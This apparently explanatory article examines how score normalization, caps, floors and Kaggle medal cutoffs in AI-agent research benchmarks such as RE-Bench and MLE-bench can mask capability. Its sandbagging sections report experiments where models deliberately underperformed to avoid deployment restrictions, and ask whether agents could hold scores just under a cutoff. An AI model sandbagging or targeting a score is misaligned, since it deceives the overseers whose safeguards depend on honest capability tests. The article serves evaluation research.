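# Can normalized scores and medal thresholds hide what an AI agent can do?

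## What do open-ended machine-learning benchmarks ask an agent to do, and why would a low score matter?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing and comparing AI systems. Many benchmarks consist of questions with an answer key, and the score is the share of questions a system gets right. Machine-learning research has no answer key. A new image classifier, or a program rewritten to run faster, may work better or worse than the previous version, and could nearly always be improved further. To test this kind of work, evaluators give an AI system a dataset, a slow program or a damaged model and measure how much the system improves it.

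These benchmarks test AI agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with their environment, with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that repeatedly executes the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and may last from minutes to a whole day. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end quite differently, because both the text the model generates and the training of whatever the agent builds are partly random.

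### Tasks without an answer key

An open-ended task is one that no single answer completes. One example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR supplies a simple, slow version of a function and asks for a fast kernel that does the same thing. A kernel is a short low-level program that carries out one calculation on a graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI models run. Tests check that the new code still computes the right function, and after that only the running time counts. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in December 2024, Neev Parikh of METR said that the best kernel from any participant, human or machine, came from o1-preview, an OpenAI model of that year. A METR colleague then wrote a better one by combining it with ideas from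 the other solutions, and Parikh thought the theoretical limit was still some way off.

This task's raw score, the quantity it measures directly, is running time. For a classifier, the raw score might be accuracy on examples kept out of its training. For a language model, it might be validation loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting unfamiliar text. METR wanted tasks with a high ceiling, so that even a strong agent has room to improve, and a low floor, so that a weak agent scores above zero early on.

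Raw scores from different tasks are hard to combine because units such as milliseconds and percentages have no meaningful average. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this difficulty in their own benchmark, *MLE-bench*. Benchmark authors therefore convert raw scores into a common form. One method places each result on a scale between a weak solution and a strong one. Another applies a cutoff, which turns a continuous result into a pass or a fail. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) write in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that most agent benchmarks reduce a run to a pass or a fail.

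### RE-Bench and MLE-bench

METR's RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), released in November 2024, has seven tasks. Two reward speed, and in these the agent must make a kernel or a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster. Three reward low loss. In these the agent must predict the best settings for a large model from experiments on much smaller ones, build a language model without using division or exponentiation, or repair a model whose word representations METR has secretly shuffled. In the last two, the agent trains the small model GPT-2 to answer questions better, or writes prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems. Each task begins with a weak but working solution, which scores 0. The task's designer also prepares a reference solution, typically over several days or a week, which scores 1. Agents can check their score as they work. *How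 Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts, to compare agents with people.

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, grades agents by medal cutoffs. Its 75 tasks are past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. One competition was about how mRNA vaccines break down, and another was about detecting ink in ancient scrolls. The agent has up to 24 hours to train a model and submit a file of predictions. A grading program computes the raw score and compares it with the competition's human leaderboard, where a high enough rank earns a bronze, silver or gold medal. The main reported result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. During a run, the agent can check whether its file is valid, but it does not learn its score.

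### Why developers measure this ability

An AI system that can do machine-learning research could help to build its successors, and if they were better at research, they might speed up progress further. Bengio and colleagues think that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR also regards research ability as an early warning, because a model that can improve itself may soon acquire other abilities that nobody has yet tested for.

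Chan and colleagues, who built MLE-bench, also warned that agents able to improve their own training code could advance frontier models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone learns to secure and control those models. They proposed the benchmark as a measure of model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and pointed to similar provisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under these policies, a high score obliges the developer to take precautions, while a low score lets it keep its existing safeguards.

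A low score is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. Chan and colleagues believe that a model which solves a large fraction of MLE-bench can probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Even if they are right, a model that solves few of them may still have the ability. A high score is fairly direct evidence of skill, cheating and memorised solutions aside, because a good kernel is hard to produce by accident. But a poor kernel can come from an agent that could not do better or from one that could have and for some reason didn't. Even a low score that reflected an agent's true ability on the benchmark would not show how well it could do real AI research, because Kaggle competitions come with clean data and a clear goal, and Chan and colleagues concede that real research often has neither.

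### What can produce a low score

The obvious explanation for a low score is lack of ability, and the early results contain plenty of evidence for it. Chan and colleagues saw agents run commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended their own runs. The agents also rarely considered how long their code would take. In METR's tests, agents produced a first solution within minutes and then kept returning to the same approach for hours. Nothing in either account suggests that these agents were deliberately underperforming.

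Poor elicitation is harder to rule out. Elicitation is the prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's full ability, and its effect can be larger than the difference between one model and the next. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. With AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, the model won medals in 8.7% of attempts. With the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB, it won medals in 4.4% and 0.8%. This was partly because the two weaker scaffolds tended to end their runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although the agent was instructed to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to continue. An evaluator who saw only the medal counts could not have told whether the scaffold had ended a run early or the agent had stopped on purpose.

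Time and computing budgets also affect scores. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when Chan and colleagues allowed 100 hours per competition. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes other cases, including cybersecurity agents whose performance kept improving as evaluators raised the limit on how much text the agents could process by several orders of magnitude. METR uses the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with more effort from the evaluators. It said that its first RE-Bench results came from a limited effort and that better elicitation would probably raise them substantially.

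A low score can also reflect bad luck. The strongest agent in the original MLE-bench experiments, o1-preview with AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of single attempts. Given eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. So a single failed run is weak evidence that an agent cannot do a task. But luck is only part of the explanation. If every attempt at every competition had the same independent 16.9% chance of a medal, eight attempts would have won at least one in about 77% of competitions. The actual figure is less than half that because the medals clustered in competitions that suited the agent.

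Evaluators can reduce the role of luck by repeating runs, but one attempt at all 75 MLE-bench competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours. They must also choose whether to report the average over single attempts or best-of-k, the best result among k runs of the same task. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two are useful for different operational questions. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports at least one medal on 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, with three runs at each. That figure is not comparable with 16.9%, which describes single attempts. It exceeds the 34.1% that o1-preview reached with eight attempts, so repetition alone cannot explain the rise, but the scaffold and the model both changed as well.

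### Sandbagging

The remaining explanation is that the agent underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, define it as a model concealing its true capabilities. They warn that developers might release such a model with fewer safeguards than it needs, while users and outside parties are unaware of the risk. "Deliberately" need not imply anything about an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define deceptive capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and set aside the question of consciousness.

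Bengio and colleagues cite several experiments that produced this behaviour, at least in constructed settings. Models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment. However, a model may consider underperforming without doing it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* mentions a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, considered it in its written reasoning and then gave the honest answer.

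A sandbagging model, unlike one that lacks ability, can do better under other conditions. Taylor and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it, and the password could not contain any help with the questions. Evaluators of a real model have no password, so they see one level of performance and have to guess whether the model can do better. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes sandbagging as harder to detect than other kinds of misbehaviour because the standard of comparison is the model's capability, which may be unknown.

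Better elicitation helps to some extent because it can recover hidden performance whatever caused the shortfall. An improvement therefore does not prove that the model was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on a correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models' scores rose to their full level, but some models that were not sandbagging improved too. All of these experiments used tests with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks, which include those in RE-Bench and MLE-bench.

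### Aiming at a level

A sandbagging agent might simply do badly, or it might aim for a chosen level of performance, which is called targeting. The most important level for safety is just below a cutoff, where the agent avoids whatever a pass would trigger but still looks reasonably competent.

Studies of question-and-answer tests come close to this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of much research on scheming by AI systems, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This shows that the model sandbagged in response to a cutoff, but not that it could place its score just under 50%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework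 in Practice* (2026) summarises a more direct test, in which researchers measured models' normal accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, then instructed them to hit specified accuracies and compared the results. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more prone to sandbagging in this setup. Because the researchers had told the models to do it, the study is evidence about their ability to sandbag, not their inclination.

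Targeting a particular score is also easier on a multiple-choice exam, because a model that knows the answers can decide how many to get wrong. An agent working on a kernel or a classifier has no such count to adjust, and its raw score depends on how its code runs or how training turns out. Do cutoffs still make targeting possible on open-ended tasks? If an agent deliberately kept its results just below a cutoff, would continuous scores reveal it, or would they look like the near misses of an agent doing its best?

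## How is a result placed on a scale between a starting solution and a reference solution?

Suppose an agent starts with a kernel that runs in 100 milliseconds (ms), and the task's designer has written a reference kernel that runs in 10 ms. The agent submits a kernel that runs in 30 ms. This removes most of the running time, but the kernel still takes three times as long as the designer's. Depending on the formula, the result falls anywhere from a quarter to more than three quarters of the way from the starting solution to the reference solution.

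### The linear scale

The simplest formula gives the fraction of that distance which the agent has covered:

$$s = \frac{J - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s$ is the normalized score, and $J$, $J_{\text{base}}$ and $J_{\text{ref}}$ are the raw scores of the agent, the starting solution and the reference solution. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that equals the reference scores 1. For running time, where lower is better, the top and bottom of the fraction are both negative, so the signs cancel. The reference saves 90 ms and the agent's kernel saves 70 ms, so the agent scores 70/90, or 0.78.

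*RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into tasks for agents, uses this formula. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Kaggle competitions. On its scale, a submission that does nothing useful scores 0 and one that just reaches the gold medal threshold scores 100.

An evaluator could also measure a kernel's speed by its throughput, the number of times it can run in a second. The starting kernel runs 10 times a second, the reference 100 times and the agent's kernel about 33 times. The agent has gained about 23 of the 90 runs per second between the starting kernel and the reference, so the same formula gives 0.26, compared with 0.78 for running time. A kernel that takes 5 ms, half the reference's time, scores 1.06 on running time and 2.11 on throughput. Neither measure is more correct, so the score depends on the evaluator's choice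 of unit as well as the agent's performance.

### The logarithmic scale

A second formula measures improvement in proportions:

$$s = \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}$$

The symbols mean the same as before, and the base of the logarithm doesn't affect the score. The reference is ten times faster than the starting kernel, so a tenfold speedup scores 1, and each further tenfold speedup adds 1. The 30 ms kernel is 3.3 times faster than the starting kernel and scores 0.52. The 5 ms kernel is 20 times faster and scores 1.30. Throughput gives the same scores as running time, because inverting both ratios changes the sign of both logarithms, and the signs cancel.

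| Running time of the agent's kernel | Linear in running time | Linear in throughput | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | −1.11 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| 100 ms (starting solution) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 ms | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 10 ms (reference solution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 ms | 1.06 | 2.11 | 1.30 |
| 1 ms | 1.10 | 11.00 | 2.00 |

None of the three scales measures difficulty. Parikh agreed on The Cognitive Revolution that progress beyond the reference is much harder than the first improvements on the starting solution. On the logarithmic scale, every halving of the running time raises the score by the same amount, although the fourth halving may take far more skill than the first. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the agent has half the ability of the person who wrote the reference.

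### Which scale RE-Bench uses

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), the public repository of the tasks, defines the raw score for both speed tasks as the logarithm of the running time. The starting kernel takes 4.76 ms and the reference 1.6 ms. The starting fine-tuning script takes 272 seconds and the reference 94. When the podcast's host asked whether a RE-Bench score is a straight line between the starting and reference times, Parikh loosely agreed, but may have meant a straight line through their logarithms. That is equivalent to the log-ratio formula, since $\log J - \log J_{\text{base}} = \log(J/J_{\text{base}})$. A straight line through the logarithms gives a fine-tuning script that finishes in 160 seconds a score of about 0.5, while a straight line through the seconds would give it 0.63.

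For two of the three loss tasks, the damaged model and the language model built without division, METR also transforms the raw score by subtracting 1.5 from the loss and taking the logarithm. The 1.5 is presumably a loss that no realistic model could get below, so subtracting it leaves the avoidable part. The damaged model starts at a loss of 10.5, and the reference solution brings it down to 2.8. An agent that reached 4 would score 0.84 on the plain loss but 0.66 on METR's version, which leaves more of the scale for the later, smaller reductions. In the third loss task, the agent chooses settings for a large model and predicts its loss. METR combines the loss at those settings with the error in the prediction, and its summary doesn't mention a logarithm.

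The remaining two tasks use plain percentages. GPT-2's answers win 54% of comparisons at the start and 85% with the reference solution. GPT-3.5 solves none of the 175 programming problems at the start and 13% with the reference solution. The log-ratio formula could not score the programming task, because it would have to divide by a starting score of zero. If METR draws a straight line between the two percentages, the maximum score would be 1.48 for the GPT-2 chatbot and 7.7 for the programming task.

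Human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours, according to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). On the kernel task, that score would correspond to a runtime of about 2.4 ms, or twice the speed of the starting solution.

### Floors

A program that crashes has no running time, so the evaluator has to assign it a score, usually 0. Many benchmarks also raise every negative score to 0, with good reason. Without this floor, a kernel that took a full second would score −10 on linear running time and cancel out ten results that matched the reference.

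METR used a floor of this kind in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which tested agents on KernelBench, a collection of tasks in which the agent speeds up code written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. METR took the best of many attempts, and if every attempt was slower than the original code, it counted the original code as the result. The recorded speedup could therefore never fall below 1. This is reasonable for measuring how much an agent would help its user, because the user would keep the original code if the agent's code were slower.

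The floor is more of a problem when the score is used to judge ability. In the running example, it gives the same 0 to an agent that submits the starting kernel untouched, an agent whose kernel takes 200 ms, and an agent whose very fast kernel has a bug and computes the wrong function. The last agent may be close to an excellent solution. *RSI-Forge* also has another model check each submission and assign zero reward to any that breaks the task's rules, however well it performs. Withholding credit for cheating makes sense, but the zero should not count as evidence that the agent lacked skill.

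How much a floor hides also depends on which result scores 0. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) gives agents the code of real research projects and measures their percentage improvement over the originally published result. It floors the score at 0, so a 0 can mean either "parity or failure". Its zero is a published research result rather than a deliberately weak solution like RE-Bench's, so an agent that builds a good model but falls just short of the publication gets the same score as one that builds nothing.

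*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can design better learning algorithms, uses a scale with three fixed points: an uninformative model at the bottom, the baseline that the agent tries to beat in the middle, and the best value the metric can take at the top. A submission that doesn't beat the baseline still scores somewhere between the uninformative model and the baseline. On most of the benchmark's tasks, most submissions fall in that range, and a floor at the baseline would have given them all the same score.

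### Caps and compression

A cap at 1 also hides differences between results at or above the reference. Kernels that take 10 ms, 5 ms and 1 ms all score 1, although the fastest runs ten times as fast as the slowest. Anyone with the running times can undo the cap later, but the capped scores alone are not enough. Dong and colleagues could not give credit above the reference to METR's runs on a set of 210 tasks, because METR had released the scores already capped.

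Even without an explicit cap, a score on the linear scale in running time cannot exceed 1.11, which is what a kernel that took no time at all would score. Halving the reference's time therefore raises the score by only 0.06, from 1 to 1.06. If repeated runs of one agent vary by a few hundredths, that gain is hard to distinguish from noise. The same halving adds 0.30 on the logarithmic scale and 1.11 on the linear scale in throughput.

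Percentage improvement has the same weakness for quantities where lower is better. Under the formula in *DeltaML-Bench*, the 10 ms kernel is a 90% improvement on the starting solution and the 5 ms kernel is a 95% improvement. For a classifier, the result also depends on whether the evaluator measures accuracy or error rate. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy is a 5.6% improvement, but the same change measured as error rate, from 10% to 5%, is a 50% improvement.

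One reason to cap scores is that an extremely good result is sometimes a mistake. METR removed one KernelBench solution because it was far too fast. The program had apparently received memory that already contained the correct answer, so it didn't have to compute it. A cap limits how much errors like this affect the score when nobody notices them, but it limits the credit for real improvements by the same amount. A better test of whether the program works would remove the error without reducing that credit.

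*MLS-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of research on AI methods, scores results between 0 and 1, with its worst baseline at 0 and its best baseline at 0.5, which leaves room above the best known method. For a metric with a known best value, it takes the fraction of the distance from the worst baseline to that value that a result covers, and raises it to the power that puts the best baseline at 0.5. For the kernel, with 0 ms as the best value, the power is about 6.6. The 5 ms kernel then scores 0.71 and the 1 ms kernel 0.94, both clearly above the reference. However, the 30 ms kernel scores only 0.10, although it is more than three times as fast as the starting solution, because a bounded scale that gives more room to some results leaves less for others.

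### Strong and weak references

All of these scores depend on how good the reference is. If the designer of the kernel task had been in a hurry and stopped at a 50 ms reference, the 30 ms, 10 ms and 5 ms kernels would all receive full marks with a cap at 1. Without a cap, the same 30 ms kernel would score 1.4 instead of 0.78 on linear running time. A score of 1 therefore means very little unless you know who wrote the reference and how hard they tried. Some of METR's human experts beat even its carefully prepared references.

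A small gap between the two solutions can also inflate scores. SWE-fficiency is a benchmark in which agents speed up existing software, and in one of its tasks the human expert's version is only 1.001 times as fast as the original. An agent that doubled the speed of that program would score almost 700 on the logarithmic scale. Dong and colleagues calculate that without a cap, this one task would account for a third of the benchmark's total score. They recommend setting a minimum margin in advance and excluding tasks whose reference solution beats the starting solution by less than that. For SWE-fficiency, they kept the 430 of 498 tasks in which the expert's version was at least 1.2 times as fast as the original.

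A weak starting solution makes progress look larger. KernelBench tasks begin with simple PyTorch code, and METR warns that improving this code is much easier than improving code that specialists have already optimised. A twofold speedup, which is ordinary over simple code, could be a considerable achievement over a specialist's kernel.

Even if the starting and reference solutions are well chosen, their recorded times can go out of date, because running times depend on the machine. If the evaluator timed the starting kernel at 100 ms and later tested agents on a chip twice as fast, an agent that changed nothing would record 50 ms and score 0.56 on the linear running-time scale and 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. Dong and colleagues avoid this by timing both solutions again on the machine that runs the agent's solution, and using only the ratios between the times.

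### A log-ratio capped at 3

Dong and colleagues argue for one particular combination of these elements. If $r$ stands for a submission's score on the logarithmic scale, their score for it is

$$s = G \cdot \min(3, \max(0, r))$$

The first factor, $G$, is a gate that equals 1 if the submission passes an automatic validity test, such as a check that the kernel computes the right function, and 0 if it fails. The second factor is the log-ratio, clipped to stay between 0 and 3. In the running example, a kernel reaches the cap at 0.1 ms, a thousand times faster than the starting solution. A kernel that fails the test scores 0 however fast it is, but a valid kernel can score above 0 without beating the reference.

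They derive the logarithm from two requirements on a score for a positive quantity, such as running time. The first is that it should not depend on the unit. Switching from milliseconds to seconds divides $J$ and $J_{\text{base}}$ by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the score should be some function $f$ of the ratio $J/J_{\text{base}}$. The second is that credit should add up when improvements follow one another. If one change multiplies the quantity by $x$ and the next multiplies it by $y$, the credit for both together should be the sum of the credit for each:

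$$f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$$

The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of the logarithm, $f(x) = k\log x$. Setting $k$ to $1/\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})$ gives the reference a score of 1 and produces the log-ratio formula.

The linear scale meets the first requirement, since it also gives the same score in seconds as in milliseconds, but it fails the second because it doesn't give consistent credit for each step. Suppose an agent finds two improvements to the 100 ms kernel, one that doubles its speed and one that makes it five times faster. If the agent doubles the speed first, that step takes the kernel from 100 to 50 ms and earns 0.56 on the linear scale. If it doubles the speed second, the same step takes the kernel from 20 to 10 ms and earns 0.11. On the logarithmic scale, the doubling earns 0.30 in either order.

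One could reject the second requirement. Someone who pays for computing time may care about seconds saved, so the first doubling of speed is worth more to them. The proportional view seems more natural for comparing skill, although equal ratios may not be equally hard to achieve, just as equal steps on the other scales may not be.

Dong and colleagues do not derive the cap and call it a convention. It stops any single task from adding more than $3/n$ to an average over $n$ tasks. They tested it on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. The cap affected only 4% of runs. Changing it to 2, or removing it, made little difference to how closely the ranking of models agreed with their ratings against human contestants.

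A cap at 3 can still hide differences between solutions if the reference is weak. With the hurried designer's 50 ms kernel as the reference, a score of 3 requires only an eightfold speedup, to 12.5 ms, so the 10 ms and 5 ms kernels would again get the same score. Dong and colleagues treat scores that often reach the cap as a sign that the reference is weak and needs replacing.

The formula also still has a floor of 0, which it gives to a broken kernel, a slower kernel and an unchanged one. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the share of runs that pass the gate before the average score, so readers can see how many of the zeros were invalid submissions. Evaluators would still need the raw running times to distinguish a slower kernel from an unchanged one.

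### Averaging across tasks

A benchmark usually reports one number for all its tasks, and the choice of scale determines which tasks affect that number most. Suppose two agents each attempt ten copies of the kernel task. The first matches the reference on all ten. The second achieves 1 ms on one and submits the starting kernel on the other nine. On linear throughput, the first agent averages 1.0 and the second 1.1, so the agent that made no progress on nine tasks ranks higher. On the logarithmic scale, they average 1.0 and 0.2.

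This happens with real results on ALE-Bench, where scores in one contest span four orders of magnitude. When Dong and colleagues used the linear formula, 79% of the total score came from the top 5% of tasks, or two of the 40 contests. With the log-ratio, the top 5% contributed 11%. An agent could improve on the other 38 contests and barely change its linear average, so an average of continuous scores can hide ability even when no individual score does.

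The same choice arises in benchmarks that report speedups directly, as a choice between kinds of mean. Suppose an agent achieves speedups of 1, 1, 1 and 30 on four tasks. The arithmetic mean is 8.25, which suggests that the agent is good at the work in general. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, is about 2.3. Calculating it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the speedups and then converting back. METR used the geometric mean for KernelBench, where the best solutions from all the models it tested gave an average speedup of 2.01, although the largest single speedup was 30. Tam and colleagues use it for their kernel tests because it is less sensitive to very large speedups.

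The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals, goes further and gives 1.3 for the same four tasks, because it depends mostly on the worst results. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean in which failed tasks dominate. When Dong and colleagues used it to compare seven models, all of them were statistically tied. The average hid the differences between the models even though every underlying measurement was continuous.

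### Quantities with no natural zero

The argument for the logarithm applies to quantities like running time, for which "twice as much" has a clear meaning, but not to many Kaggle metrics. Dong and colleagues score quantities with no natural zero on the linear scale instead, with the same floor at 0 and cap at 3.

Suppose the starting classifier is right 80% of the time, the reference 96% and the agent's classifier 90%. The log-ratio formula gives the agent 0.65 if the evaluator counts correct answers and 0.43 if the evaluator counts errors, while the linear formula gives 0.63 either way. In the kernel example, it was instead the logarithmic score that stayed the same under two equally good descriptions. The right formula therefore depends on which changes of description should leave the score unchanged.

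Some benchmarks therefore choose a transformation for each metric. *AI4AI-Bench* leaves success rates as they are but takes the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so taking its logarithm puts it on the same scale as the losses that other tasks report directly.

*OR-License* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems from business, divides the agent's result by an expert's. This ratio makes sense only if both results are positive. Investment returns can be negative, so the benchmark adds 1 to each return, which gives the final value of each unit of money invested. This avoids negative values but makes relative differences between positive returns look smaller. If the agent earns 2% and the expert 1%, the agent's return is twice the expert's, but the ratio of the final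 values is only about 1.01.

A linear scale for Kaggle metrics requires choosing what counts as zero. For MLE-bench, Dong and colleagues place zero at the median human submission and 1 at the gold-medal threshold. Tam and colleagues also use the gold threshold as the reference, but place zero at a submission that does nothing. If doing nothing scores 0.50, the median entrant scores 0.80 and the gold threshold is 0.90, an agent that reaches 0.85 is 50% of the way to gold by the first method and 88% by the second. An agent that equals the median entrant is at 0% by the first and 75% by the second. Tam and colleagues report averages between 70 and 95 out of 100, which would probably be much lower if the scale began at the median human submission.

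## How do Kaggle-style medals turn a result into pass or fail?

Some evaluators use the gold threshold from Kaggle's medal rules to set the top of a linear scale. MLE-bench applies those rules directly, and a submission that misses bronze, even narrowly, earns nothing.

### From a file of predictions to a medal

An MLE-bench attempt ends with a CSV file, a table of the agent's predictions for every example in the test set. If the agent leaves no file in the required place, the attempt fails. MLE-bench also requires the predictions to come from a model the agent built, because an agent that filled in the table directly might be recalling answers from its own training data. A second language model checks the logs for violations of this rule. A plagiarism detector compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition, and a similarity of more than 60% to any of them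 disqualifies the attempt.

Chan and colleagues wrote each competition's grading program from Kaggle's description of the metric, so evaluators can compute raw scores on their own machines.

The program then works out where the score would have placed on the human leaderboard. A Kaggle competition may have both a public leaderboard, which gives entrants a score while the competition is running, and a private one, which determines the final ranking. Chan and colleagues use snapshots of the private leaderboard from May to August 2024, because they found that entrants sometimes tuned their submissions too closely to the public one. The rank needed for a medal depends on how many teams took part.

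| Medal | 0–99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10 + 0.2% of teams | Top 10 + 0.2% of teams |

The cutoffs change fairly smoothly from one column to the next. The top 100 is 40% of a competition with 250 teams and about 10% of one with 999. Kaggle wants a medal to represent a similar achievement in small and large competitions. Not every Kaggle competition awards medals, but MLE-bench applies the table to all 75 of its competitions.

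Under these rules, gold is easier to win in some competitions than in others. One competition, about detecting insults in online comments, had only 50 teams, so gold goes to the top five. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six versions of an agent three times each on this competition, and 17 of the 18 submissions won gold. On a much larger competition about toxic comments, none of their 18 submissions won a medal.

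MLE-bench's headline figure counts medals of all colours together, so bronze is the only cutoff that affects it. For $N$ attempts, the figure is

$$\text{medal rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \text{ reaches } b_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_i$ is the raw score of attempt $i$ and $b_i$ is the bronze threshold in that competition. This is what it means to binarize a score. A gold adds no more to the rate than a bronze, and a near miss adds no more than an unreadable file.

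The 2024 results for o1-preview show how different the attempts that score zero can be. The agent won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. In another 12.5% it beat the median human entry but missed bronze, in 53.4% it submitted a valid file that didn't beat the median, and in the remaining 17.2% it produced no valid file. Chan and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard. When they checked in October 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

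### New test sets, old leaderboards

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends, so outsiders have nothing to grade a new submission against. In these cases, Chan and colleagues set aside part of the original training data, usually 10%, as a new test set, since the answers for that data are public. The agent trains on the rest.

The comparison with human scores is therefore inexact. The agent has less training data than the human entrants had, which puts it at a disadvantage, and its test examples may be easier or harder than the originals. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-level submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboards on the new test sets. They expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average".

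An average over 75 competitions is less reassuring when a single competition has a very crowded leaderboard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MLZero*, list the medal thresholds for 21 of the easier competitions. In one of these, Tabular Playground December 2021, the metric is accuracy, and the bronze, silver and gold thresholds are all 0.9566 when rounded to four decimal places. The new test set has about 400,000 rows. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen rows typically differs from $p$ by about

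$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9566 \times 0.0434}{400{,}000}} \approx 0.0003$$

The variation in score from the random choice of test rows is at least three times the gap between the bronze and gold thresholds, which is less than 0.0001. More than a hundred human teams finished within that gap. A different random choice of rows could therefore move the same model from gold to no medal.

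Human entrants also competed under different conditions from agents. Fang and colleagues object that MLE-bench gives agents neatly prepared data, and that many of the human scores were set with weaker hardware and older algorithms. Chan and colleagues recognise that agents can use methods invented after a competition closed. On the other hand, human entrants often had weeks or months, while an agent has a day. A medal therefore shows how an agent's score compares with old human scores, but not that the agent would have beaten those people under equal conditions.

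### The rule applied to one competition

Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification avoids the problem of new test data because Kaggle released the original test answers after the competition. Entrants built models to detect several kinds of abusive comment. The metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the kinds of abuse. For each kind, AUC is the probability that the model scores a random comment of that kind higher than a random comment that isn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

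The competition had 4,539 teams. Gold goes to the top 10 plus 0.2% of all teams, rounded down:

$$10 + \lfloor 0.002 \times 4{,}539 \rfloor = 10 + 9 = 19$$

The team in 19th place scored 0.9874, so that is the gold threshold. Silver goes to the top 5%, or about 227 teams, and requires 0.9867. Bronze goes to the top 10%, or about 454 teams, and requires 0.9864. The median score was 0.9808.

An agent that scores 0.9863 would have beaten almost 90% of the human teams, but it misses bronze by 0.0001. A second agent that scores 0.9864 wins bronze, although its model gets only one more pair of comments right in every 10,000. The medal rate counts the first agent as a fail, like one that guessed at random, and the second as a pass, like the winner of the competition.

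### Wide and narrow bands below bronze

The gap between the median score and the bronze threshold varies greatly across competitions. This table combines thresholds from Fang and colleagues with team counts from Ko and colleagues. Higher scores are better in all six competitions.

| Competition | Teams | Median | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Toxic Comment | 4,539 | 0.9808 | 0.9864 | 0.9867 | 0.9874 |
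| Random Acts of Pizza | 462 | 0.5996 | 0.6921 | 0.7648 | 0.9791 |
| Detecting Insults | 50 | 0.7784 | 0.7911 | 0.8231 | 0.8332 |
| Tabular Playground December 2021 | 1,189 | 0.9534 | 0.9566 | 0.9566 | 0.9566 |
| English Text Normalization | 261 | 0.9904 | 0.9904 | 0.9914 | 0.9972 |
| Aerial Cactus Identification | 1,221 | 0.9991 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

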